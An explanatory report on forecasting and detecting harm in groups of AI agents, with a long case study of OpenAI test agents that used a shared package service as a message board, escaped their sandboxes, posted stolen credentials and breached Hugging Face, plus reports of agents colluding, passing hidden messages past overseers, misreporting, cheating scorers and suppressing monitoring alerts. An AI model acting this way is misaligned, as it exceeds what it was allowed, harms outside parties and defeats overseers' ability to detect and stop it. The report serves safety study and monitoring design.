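# Predicting harm in groups of AI agents before it happens

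## What it means to predict harm among AI agents

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The model plans a step, carries it out with software tools such as a browser or a payment system, reads the result and plans again. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages, share tools or affect one another's work. An agent ecosystem consists of many agents, often from different operators, that meet in shared services or markets. Predicting harm in such groups means looking for early signs that the agents' joint activity will cause damage, such as an unapproved payment, an urgent patient left without an appointment or a break-in.

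Businesses still seldom connect their agents on purpose. For *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups on behalf of the Australian government. They had not yet seen an organisation deliberately link agents across several business functions, but agents still interacted through shared documents, calendars and code.

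### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

A test of a single agent shows how it responds to inputs the tester chose, but in a group, many inputs come from other agents. *AgentForesight* (2026) describes a task in which a search agent returned the wrong town at step 3, Horwich instead of Bolton, and a manager agent kept that answer to the end. The manager might well have passed a test that supplied the right town.

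In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say that an agent has adopted a false claim if its output entails the claim, or if its conclusion would fail without it. Suppose one agent wrongly writes that a program requires version 2 of a software library. The next agent may produce code that runs only with version 2 without repeating the sentence, so a search for the original wording would miss the error. Xie and colleagues call it false consensus when the average share of agents that have adopted the claim rises above a set level and stays above it for several rounds.

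Deviation from a goal can spread between agents in the same way. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a simulated stock-trading task in which recent models mostly kept to their goal when they started fresh. When given the record of a weaker agent that had already strayed, the same models often strayed too, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. If an operator replaces a weak model with a better one halfway through a job, the better model may therefore continue the weak one's deviation.

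Testing each agent more thoroughly cannot close this gap in general, as *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves. The paper defines a system as unsafe if some agent, at some step, requests a program from a set of dangerous ones. It then constructs two families of agents that are all safe on every possible input when they run alone, but each agent forms an unsafe system when paired with its counterpart in the other family. The proof shows that such pairs exist, but experiments are needed to find out how often they occur among agents that people actually build.

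*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports such experiments in simulated workplaces with current models. The tasks were chosen so that a model could handle any single request, and the experiments compared one agent that served every user with a team in which each agent served one. In one setting, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. A case succeeds if the urgent patient gets a slot before the deadline and the displaced patient gets a new one. When the facts about urgency arrived over several calls, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents succeeded in 70.2% of cases and the single agent in 84.6%. For GPT-5.6-sol, the rates were 56.9% for teams and 92.6% for the single agent.

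Missing information was only part of the problem. For 80% of the patients the Opus 5 teams failed in these scenarios, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end, but no agent made the booking. With three extra instructions to every agent, the Opus 5 teams reached 95.3% across all the clinic scenarios, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. So the same models can work well or badly as a team, depending on how the operator sets up the work.

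A group of agents can also be more effective than a single agent but less ethical. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents in simulated consultancy and software tasks, even though developers had trained every member to behave well. Single agents refused more often, which accounts for only part of the difference. In a team, one agent made a first proposal and others with different specialisms refined it, and the resulting proposals were more effective but less ethical.

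All of these are emergent risks, risks that come from the interaction of agents and do not show in tests of each agent alone.

### Failure modes and risk factors

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, offer a taxonomy that later work on the subject often cites. They separate the ways in which a group fails from the conditions that make failure more likely. There are three failure modes:

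- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to act together.
- Conflict: agents with different goals reach an outcome worse than one available to them, in the sense that some agent could have gained without loss to any other.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where cooperation is unwanted. Among one operator's agents, this means coordination among some of them toward an outcome that the operator did not approve.

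Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment on miscoordination with two versions of GPT-3.5, now a very old model. They trained one to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to the left, following an Indian convention. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, even though each version followed the rules it had learned. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40.

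Their example of conflict comes from a benchmark in which agents share a fishery, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even with the best language models of 2024, the resource collapsed in nearly half of the runs. For collusion, they point to German petrol stations, where margins rose by 28% in markets with two sellers after stations adopted price-setting algorithms. Those algorithms were far simpler than today's agents, and the evidence of collusion is the rise in margins itself.

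The seven risk factors can feed any of the three failures.

| Risk factor | How it contributes to harm |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents have facts that others lack, which leads to errors, deception or conflict |
| Network effects | A small change in one agent or one connection alters the behaviour of the whole group |
| Selection pressures | Training, competition and users' choices favour agents with undesirable traits |
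| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and set off feedback loops |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises and miss shared gains, or they make credible threats |
| Emergent agency | The group acquires goals or abilities that no member has |
| Multi-agent security | Connections among agents open new routes for attack |

Hammond and colleagues stress that the factors overlap and that the list is incomplete. When they wrote, groups of advanced agents were rare outside tightly controlled settings, and much of the taxonomy was a warning about the future. Real cases have since occurred. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a spying campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Hackers used Anthropic's model Claude to split the operation into harmless-looking tasks and had other Claude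 agents carry them out. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Four tasks on one timeline

In this field, "prediction" covers several activities that require different evidence. They differ in when they happen relative to two events: the onset, which is the step at which the unwanted behaviour begins, and the harm itself.

Forecasting estimates, before a run starts, how likely that kind of run is to go wrong, so it cannot use anything the agents do in the run. Early warning raises an alarm during the run but before the onset. Detection raises an alarm after the onset, and is still useful if the alarm comes before the harm. Once the harm has happened, attribution identifies the agent and the step responsible.

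An invented run shows where each one falls. A company has a search agent that finds offers and a purchasing agent that places orders. Orders above $5,000 require a manager's approval.

| Step | What happens | Task at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 | The operator tries out the two agents in simulated purchases | Forecasting |
| 1–5 | The search agent finds pumps for $40,000 | Early warning |
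| 6–7 | The purchasing agent writes that waiting for approval would mean missing the delivery date | Early warning |
| 8 | The search agent proposes ten orders of $4,000 each (onset) | Detection |
| 9–10 | The purchasing agent drafts the orders | Detection |
| 11 | A monitor raises an alarm | Detection |
| 12–14 | The purchasing agent submits the orders | Detection |
| 15 | $40,000 leaves the company's account without approval (harm) | Too late to prevent the loss |
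| After 15 | An investigator reads the record | Attribution |

The alarm at step 11 comes three steps after the onset and four steps before the harm, so a vendor could truthfully advertise it as an early warning even though a researcher who measures from the onset would record a late detection. Lead time, the time or number of steps from an alarm to a later event, therefore means little unless one specifies the event.

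The distinction affects what the operator can still prevent. At step 11 the operator can still cancel the orders, but the agents have already worked out a way around the approval rule. An alarm at step 6 would have let the operator settle the delivery date before either agent proposed a workaround. Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish prevention controls, which act before a failure, from recovery controls, which limit its consequences once it is under way. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) uses the onset of failure as the dividing line for single language models whose text starts to go wrong at an identifiable word or word fragment. Failures in groups of agents rarely have such a clear starting point.

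In the purchasing run, for instance, a reviewer might argue that a proposal to split an order is only talk, and that the unwanted behaviour begins when the purchasing agent submits the first order at step 12. The alarm at step 11 would then count as a warning one step early. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failed run can have several plausible responsible steps, each with its own rationale, and defines the task as finding all of them instead of just one. Any claim about early warning in groups of agents is subject to the same uncertainty, because it depends on where somebody placed the onset of the behaviour.

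Early results on attribution were poor, even though the investigator has the complete record and knows the outcome. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and tested three automated methods on them. With the models of early 2025, the best method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in 14.2%. A monitor giving early warning has less information. At each step it has only the record so far, and must either let the run continue or raise an alarm.

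### Scoring a monitor

A monitor is a program or model that scores what agents do. It raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold, a cut-off that the operator sets. The usual measures of its quality all come from counting runs. Take 1,000 invented runs:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless runs | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

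The base rate is the share of all runs that are harmful (here 50 of 1,000, or 5%). Recall is the share of harmful runs that trigger an alarm (40 of 50, or 80%). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that trigger an alarm (95 of 950, or 10%). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct (40 of 135, or about 30%).

The person answering the alarms will notice the low precision. Seven in ten of these alarms are for harmless runs, even though the recall and false-alarm rate both sound respectable. That share rises as harmful runs become rarer. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would usually also miss more of the harmful runs.

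Since every threshold gives a different table, researchers often report a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two harmful runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless runs score 0.6 and 0.1. The harmful run scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless run, so the AUROC is 0.75.

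These numbers don't measure when an alarm is raised. In the purchasing run, an alarm at step 6, step 11 or step 15 would add one to the same cell of the table, even though the money was already gone by step 15.

### Where to read a signal

A forecast can draw only on tests done before the run. An operator can simulate the agents working together or deliberately try to provoke failures, which is called red teaming. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends moving through stages that gradually expose the system to real consequences. Its advice centres on the main difficulty, which is establishing whether a test measures what it claims to measure and whether its results match what happens in use.

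Once the run begins, the agents produce a trajectory, the ordered record of their messages and actions. This is the easiest evidence for the system's operator to get, and a monitor can read it step by step. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes such a monitor, trained on past runs and their final outcomes. It warned earlier than the older methods in the comparison, which raised alarms just before the run ended. However, a trajectory contains only what the agents wrote and did, and innocent-looking text can hide a message. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues report, GPT-4 passed a hidden message to another model in this way 26% of the time without an overseer detecting it.

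The models' internal states may carry information that their text lacks. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to recognise signs of a coming failure in a model's activations, the large arrays of numbers it computes as it works. De Negri and colleagues did this for a simple fault in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. On two of three open models, the probes raised their first alarm before most of the repetitions began, but on the third they mostly raised it afterwards. The study tested only a mechanical failure in single models. The method also requires access to the activations, which a company that rents its models from a developer does not normally have.

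Some harm is hard to detect by examining any single agent. Hammond and colleagues note that a system can work as intended locally and still contribute to serious harm globally, for instance when a text becomes slightly more biased each time another agent rewrites it. They suggest monitoring the whole population of agents by tracking how much of the traffic runs between AI systems, whether clusters of agents form, and which agents are central. An organisation that runs every agent can collect this data itself. Organisations that share a platform need an agreement to pool it. Reid and colleagues point out that no central authority governs agents on the open internet, so the data will exist only if the participants build shared infrastructure to collect it.

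## The warnings before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking others without authorisation. Signs of trouble had reached OpenAI's staff weeks earlier, so the case shows what a warning can look like and that it achieves little if nobody acts on it.

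The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each gives an agent a program with a known security flaw and asks it to exploit that flaw and retrieve a secret string, the flag, as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated environments without internet access, and OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. But they could all reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages, and they used it as a message board. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

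Most public knowledge of the incident comes from two accounts dated 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report covers the whole incident, while METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concentrates on 7 to 13 July. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its investigation team included a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

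### Two months of signals

On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed for its task. It left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from these notes. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the notes, as well as instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report mentions no action in response.

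On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. They did not yet know that agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before.

Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic brought Artifactory down. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found the unauthorised account and the programs that agents had installed. OpenAI took the service offline, started a fresh copy with the known weaknesses fixed, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

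The fresh copy contained no messages. But the main model in the new runs had trained while the earlier board was in use. About 20 hours after the first of these runs began, agents were communicating through Artifactory again. On 9 July, an agent asked on the board for Hugging Face credentials. On 10 July, another agent found publicly exposed, working credentials and posted them. Early on 11 July, an agent first obtained confidential data from a Hugging Face server, and over the next two days agents gained control of parts of the company's production systems.

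The lead times below run to that first disclosure, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so they measure the time to the harm rather than to the onset.

| Date | Event | Who noticed at the time | What OpenAI did | Lead time to the breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | First note between agents | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | Nothing | 60 days |
| About 26 May | Board activity and forbidden internet access | An internal team | No reported action | About 46 days |
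| 27 June | Alert about network scanning | Responders and on-call staff | Let the run continue | 14 days |
| 5 July | Alert after the outage | Incident responders | Replaced the service and closed known weaknesses | 6 days |
| 7 July | Restart of the cyber tests | OpenAI approved it | Launched new runs | 4 days |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and open a new board | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | Nothing | 3 days |
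| 19 July | Alert about unusual account activity | Incident responders | Began stopping the runs | None: 8 days after |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach | Both companies | Informed Hugging Face and started containment | None: 9 days after |

Two weeks is ample time to stop a test, but whether the alert of 27 June counts as an early warning depends on when the unwanted behaviour began. If it began with the first note on 12 May, every alert was a late detection, but if it began with the attack on Hugging Face, the alerts of 27 June and 5 July both came early.

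The longest lead times also need a qualification, because the agents that carried out the attack started on or after 7 July and were not the ones that ran in May and June. Earlier events could only help forecast what these later agents would do. They were strong evidence for such a forecast, since agents in the same evaluation had taken over the same internal service eleven days before the restart.

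Once the new runs were under way, the signs became more specific as the breach approached. On 8 July, agents were already using the new board to ask for public evaluation material from repositories on Hugging Face, the later victim, but these requests did not yet suggest a break-in. The request for credentials came about 45 hours before the breach, and working credentials appeared 19 hours before it. Someone reading the board could have warned Hugging Face, but at the time OpenAI's monitoring of its models' reasoning focused on internal coding work and largely left out research runs like these.

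### How large the group became

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July runs. METR found that about 1,200 of them used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 11 July, after one agent confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, the share of the board's agents working on the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined to help the others, and some pressed others to risk their own tasks for the group. An alarm set to go off when most of the group had joined would have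 given no warning of the breach, because most agents joined after it had begun.

OpenAI and METR explain the attack differently. OpenAI says that the agents looked online for solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. They already had a way to produce the flags, but after reading the published paper on ExploitGym, they expected the scorer to reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. OpenAI ran no such check, so on METR's account, hundreds of agents attacked an outside company to learn about a check that did not exist. A forecaster who knew OpenAI's set-up might well have predicted cheating, but would have had little reason to predict this target or this motive.

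METR's evidence is also limited. Its team spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The team had to delegate most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and those agents made errors that the researchers sometimes noticed only much later. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the company's safeguards or its response, so everything about who at OpenAI saw which sign rests on OpenAI's own account. Jackson and Ford (2026) call the limits of the investigation "terrifying" in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*.

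### Slower signals in the training record

After the incident, OpenAI searched millions of past runs for earlier signs of the same behaviour. Its reviewers used AI tools to read the models' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. Cheating had become more common in the training runs that led to the main model. In one of those runs, OpenAI also recorded a rise in out-of-bounds probing, where an agent explores or exploits systems outside its task.

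The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat during training, but the more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply. A monitor that counted all unauthorised messages together would have shown almost no trend. The warning appears only when the serious cases are counted separately, and OpenAI separated them after it knew what the agents had gone on to do.

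Training plausibly caused part of the rise. Some agents earned a reward for an answer they reached by breaking out of the set-up, and rewarding a behaviour makes it more likely. On 8 August, before either report came out, the developer Willison (2026) suspected that training was the key to what went wrong.

Later work on the incentives supports him, though the available account is second-hand. Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors examined how the July test scored its agents. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of an October Fortune article, they found that an agent that could not solve its task received the same failing mark whether it admitted this or got caught cheating. Trying to cheat therefore could not lower such an agent's mark. The same summary describes an experiment in which Anthropic repeatedly rewarded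 a model for using known loopholes. The model then broke rules more readily in new simulations, and in one cyber exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment. Unlike a search through old records, this experiment could test whether rewarding shortcuts leads to later attacks.

OpenAI also found that most of the tasks agents discussed on the board were ones no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but 93% of those discussed. By that count, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board.

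Unsolved tasks are the most practical of the slow signals because an operator can list them before a run without reading any model's reasoning. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. But some unsolved tasks may just be very hard, and the hardest tasks show how far a new model has advanced. Instead of removing every unsolved task, operators could watch those runs more closely.

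### Why hindsight makes weak proof

None of these findings shows that anyone could have predicted the attack from the training record. OpenAI says it improved its search for this kind of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight". The reviewers knew which model had gone wrong and what it had done, and they adjusted their tools until they found more of it, a method that would find precursors to almost any disaster.

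The search also has no comparison group, because OpenAI published its trends for a training run that contributed to the attack but not for models that never attacked anyone. Cheating and probing may well have increased in those models too, in which case a rising curve is little help in predicting which model will break out. Unauthorised message boards have the same problem as a warning sign. Researchers at OpenAI told METR that the models involved had been improvising them since at least May, so agents used them for weeks in which OpenAI recorded no breach on the scale of July's.

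OpenAI has published no false-alarm rate for its retrospective search, and nobody can calculate one without results from ordinary runs. Because attacks like this are so rare, even a low rate could produce many false alarms for each correct one. A convincing test would fix the monitor and its threshold in advance, apply them to every training run over some period, and count both the attacks flagged beforehand and the false alarms.

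The same objection applies to OpenAI's replays of the incident. In August, the company said that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports further details that OpenAI gave in October. The company ran an expanded monitoring system over the recorded activity, and the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

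These figures depend on which event counts as the escape. OpenAI's timeline puts the first internet access of the July runs just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before the first disclosure of Hugging Face's data. An alert half an hour after that access would have come about three days before the disclosure, much longer than "more than 30 hours" suggests. The figure fits better with a second break-out, which OpenAI places late on 9 July. If the figure does refer to the second break-out, the system may have missed the earlier access, or OpenAI may not have counted it as an escape.

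A case from September is better evidence because nobody knew the outcome when the alarm went off. A model in training reached the live internet, and OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going and they could intervene. However, the monitoring detected the escape only after it happened, so this was not an early warning, and a single case doesn't show how often the monitoring raises false alarms.

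Recorded agents also cannot react to a monitor as live agents can, so a replay would not reveal whether agents can interfere with it. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes a lawsuit that cites an early October disclosure by OpenAI. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI had discovered that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

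### Would the production guardrails have caught it?

OpenAI also claims in its August report that the guardrails it uses for customers "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". It supports this claim with results for three safeguards, and the results show different things.

One safeguard is a set of classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI says they would have flagged the models' high-risk output in ExploitGym. This is credible, and METR thought they would likely have blocked many of the actions in the attack, though it did not test this. But ExploitGym asks every agent to hack something, so a classifier that flags hacking would probably not have distinguished the agents that attacked Hugging Face from those that attacked their assigned program. OpenAI had also turned these classifiers off, because they would have prevented the measurement the test was for.

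Another is the instructions and software that surround a model in OpenAI's products. In a new test that OpenAI built after the incident, these could cut the models' tendency to compromise out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of its previous level. The effect is large, but it makes misbehavior less frequent, not easier to detect. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, says that the rate "can" drop this far, and does not say whether the test included a board full of other agents urging the model on.

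The best support for the claim comes from auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding tool Codex. A second model checks any action that requires elevated permissions before the agent carries it out, and can block the action or ask the user. In preliminary experiments on runs from the incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI does not say how many runs it tested, and it chose only runs involved in the attack, so the results can show recall but not precision or the false-alarm rate. An operator could use such a reviewer during a capability test if it only raised alarms without blocking actions, so the need to measure full abilities does not explain why it was not used in July.

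The claim is therefore plausible for detection but unproven for telling an attack from ordinary test activity. It also addresses only part of what went wrong, because the run continued after an alarm had led responders to the message board on 27 June.

### Between the alarm and the decision

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs. This is more accurate than Jackson and Ford's statement that OpenAI missed multiple chances to spot the activity, because staff saw the board in late May and again on 27 June, and neither sighting led to a decision to stop.

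OpenAI gives no reason for the advice of 27 June. An alert about scanning may look unremarkable in a test that asks agents to hack, and the responders did not yet know about the administrator rights. They knew a week later, but the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board or did not understand what the communication between agents meant. The leaders treated the matter as a security weakness in Artifactory. OpenAI reported the weakness to its developer, JFrog, on 6 July and closed the routes it knew about. The repair did not change the model, the unsolvable tasks or the agents' ability to share a service, and all three were present when the tests resumed.

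Different people knew about different warning signs. The team in May saw agents communicate, the responders in June connected the board to ExploitGym, and the responders in July found the takeover of Artifactory. Someone who knew all three facts on 7 July would have had good reason to keep the tests closed. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

On 27 June, the run continued because nobody thought it necessary to stop it. OpenAI has since changed its rules for cases where responders are unsure. A severe alert now pages staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would probably have stopped the June run if somebody had classed the alert as severe. However, it also means that work is paused for every false alarm that staff cannot resolve in time, which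 gives them a reason to set a high threshold for severe alerts. OpenAI is also working on a system that ends a test automatically when nobody answers.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports a further allegation, that the company ignored or missed signs of the agents' escape. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The published record supports a narrower version of these allegations. By 7 July, OpenAI had good reason to expect that agents in this test would again try to leave their sandboxes.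 It is much less clear that anyone could have foreseen an attack by hundreds of agents on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face had far less information, because it could see what reached its own servers but not the board where agents were asking for its credentials. It detected the intrusion, shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them and that its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

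On 26 May, 46 days before the July breach, OpenAI agents in a separate research run used other people's exposed access tokens to create a repository and a relay program on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected to the breach. Hugging Face would have had difficulty telling the agents' requests from those of ordinary users because the tokens were valid. OpenAI had the agents' logs but appears to have reconstructed the activity only after the breach. If it had read the logs at the time and told Hugging Face, both companies would have known before the breach that OpenAI's agents could escape containment and were using stolen tokens.

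## Estimating risk before the agents start work

When OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July 2026, it knew the tasks, the shared service and much of what earlier agents had done with it. Forecasting uses such facts to estimate the probability that the next runs will go wrong. An operator can base the estimate on the team's design, on simulated runs, or on a small test, extrapolating the results to a large deployment. The evidence for these methods comes from exam questions, simulations and machine-written prompts rather than working deployments.

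### Reading risk from the design

*Before Agents Speak* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents HalluProp, a program that estimates which agents in a team will give wrong answers. It runs before any agent has written anything, using the prompt that defines each agent's role, the user's question, and a map of which agents can message which others. It outputs a risk between 0 and 1 for each agent.

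HalluProp first compares each agent's role with the question by turning both texts into lists of numbers and separating the parts of the role that fit the question from the parts that do not. An agent's own risk rises with the part that does not fit and falls with the part that does. On a question about the heart, a cardiologist's role should therefore get a lower risk score than a vague role or one from another field.

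It then estimates the probability that an error passes from the sender to the receiver on each link. The estimate depends on how well the two roles fit the question, how many agents the sender can reach, and how many the receiver hears from.

Finally, HalluProp combines the two estimates with a rule called Noisy-OR. Under this rule, an agent stays correct only if it makes no error of its own and picks up none from the agents that write to it. If only agent A writes to agent B, the formula is:

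risk of B = 1 − (1 − B's own risk) × (1 − probability of spread from A to B × risk of A)

Suppose A's risk is 0.2, half of A's errors spread to B, and B's own risk is 0.1. B's total risk is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, so the link nearly doubles B's risk. Each additional agent that sends to B adds another factor to the product. HalluProp repeats the calculation to account for errors that spread across several links, and its accuracy stops improving after about three rounds.

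Multiplying the factors is correct only if the sources of error are independent. In their 2025 report on risk analysis, Reid and colleagues warn of "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. If two senders make the same mistake for the same reason, Noisy-OR counts that mistake as two separate dangers.

Loops also distort the result. Suppose A and B write to each other, A has a 0.2 risk of making an error itself, B makes no errors of its own, and half of all errors spread along each link. All of B's errors come from A, so A's risk should stay at 0.2. After two rounds the formula gives 0.24, because it counts A's errors again when they return through B. Operators should therefore use the scores to rank agents and be wary of reading them as probabilities.

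HalluProp also needs training data from completed runs in which researchers know whether each agent was right before and after it talked to the others. An operator with a new kind of task doesn't have this data.

Lin and colleagues tested HalluProp on 500 questions from each of three collections: MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, MATH, which contains competition problems, and MedQA, which comes from medical board exams. The teams ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and two small open models, all now old, and some agents had deliberately vague or misleading roles. AUROC averaged 0.846 and ranged from 0.745 to 0.915. The agent that HalluProp ranked as riskiest answered wrongly in 83.9% of cases. However, judging by the recall figures, a team typically had about two or more agents that answered wrongly, so picking an agent at random would often have found one too.

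The map of links contributed much of this accuracy. Removing the spread of errors between agents from the calculation lowered the AUROC on GPT-3.5-turbo from 0.848 to 0.669. This is good evidence that a team's structure helps predict which members will be wrong.

Lin and colleagues then used the scores to change the team before it started work, and compared the results with those of four methods that need the agents to run first.

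| Method | What it does | Average accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Debate | Agents correct one another in a debate | 55.7% |
| Inspector | An extra agent reviews and corrects answers | 54.4% |
| SelfCheckGPT | Compares several answers to find inconsistencies | 56.7% |
| GUARDIAN | Analyses the pattern of exchanges over time | 63.5% |
| HalluProp, pruning | Stops the riskiest agent from sending messages | 63.6% |
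| HalluProp, refinement | Gives the riskiest agent a cautious, fact-checking role | 67.6% |

HalluProp took less than a second per question, while the fastest of the other methods took 53 seconds. But part of the gain from refinement may come from replacing a bad role prompt, since the researchers had planted some. The paper doesn't report a test that gives the same cautious role to a randomly chosen agent, which would have shown how much the ranking itself contributed.

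A wrong exam answer is also very different from the split order in the purchasing example. Both agents in that example had roles that suited their task, so comparing their roles with the request would probably have found nothing unusual.

### Provoking failures in simulation

An operator can look for that kind of failure by letting the agents work in a simulated company or market. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this for 15 risks in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, which Microsoft lists as *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. For each risk, they fixed the task, the rules and the definition of failure in advance. In most simulations, they then varied a condition, such as the incentives or who could see which message, and counted the failures.

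| Simulated situation | Condition | Runs with the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Three sellers keep prices high over ten rounds | Basic instructions | 1 of 5 |
| | Advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| | The same advice and a patient, reward-seeking persona | 3 of 5 |
| A medical team adopts a senior clinician's wrong plan | No mention of the clinician's experience | 0 of 10 |
| | Later agents read that the clinician is highly experienced | 10 of 10 |
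| A news team accepts a popular false story | Seven agents favour popular sources, three check facts | 6 of 10 |
| A drone misreports a map to its partner | It can gain by doing so | 8 of 8 |
| A packing agent abandons its role to avoid idle time | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 of 10 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0 of 10 |
| Two agents pass a secret number past a censor | GPT-4o mini, no code agreed beforehand | 0 of 10 |

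The medical result is the clearest. Mentioning experience was enough to turn the team from always right to always wrong, even though one agent had already proposed the correct treatment from the guidelines and the prompts included a note that authorities may be wrong.

Another simulation shows why testing a model alone can mislead. When GPT-4o received an ambiguous request on its own, it asked the user to clarify. When the same model worked as a chain of agents that booked travel or placed trades, the agents that could have noticed the ambiguity never asked, and in one run they chose a city called Springfield themselves.

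Huang and colleagues conclude that such failures arise frequently, but their counts support this only for situations designed to bring the failures out. In the news test, for example, the researchers circulated the false story widely and put its likely supporters in the majority. The 6 wrong verdicts in 10 runs therefore don't predict how often a real news team would be fooled.

Differences between conditions are more useful to an operator. In one simulation, three agents shared a processor, and an agent that finished a job could move another to the front of the queue. When the move was free, two agents tended to favour each other until the third could no longer afford to finish. An $80 fee for the move ended the alliance early and reduced the failures. There were again very few runs, but a result like this suggests a rule the operator can change before deployment.

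*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) supports this use of simulation. It argues that a list of possible failures can't show which rules or mixtures of agents produce them, so researchers should trace group behaviour back to those details. It also calls validation, or showing that a simulation matches reality, the central methodological problem for simulations built on generative agents. The packing result illustrates the difficulty, since replacing one model with another changed the count from 0 in 10 to 9 in 10. Simulations also cover only the failures their designers thought of, so new kinds of manipulation need separate tests.

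### Moving from simulation to deployment

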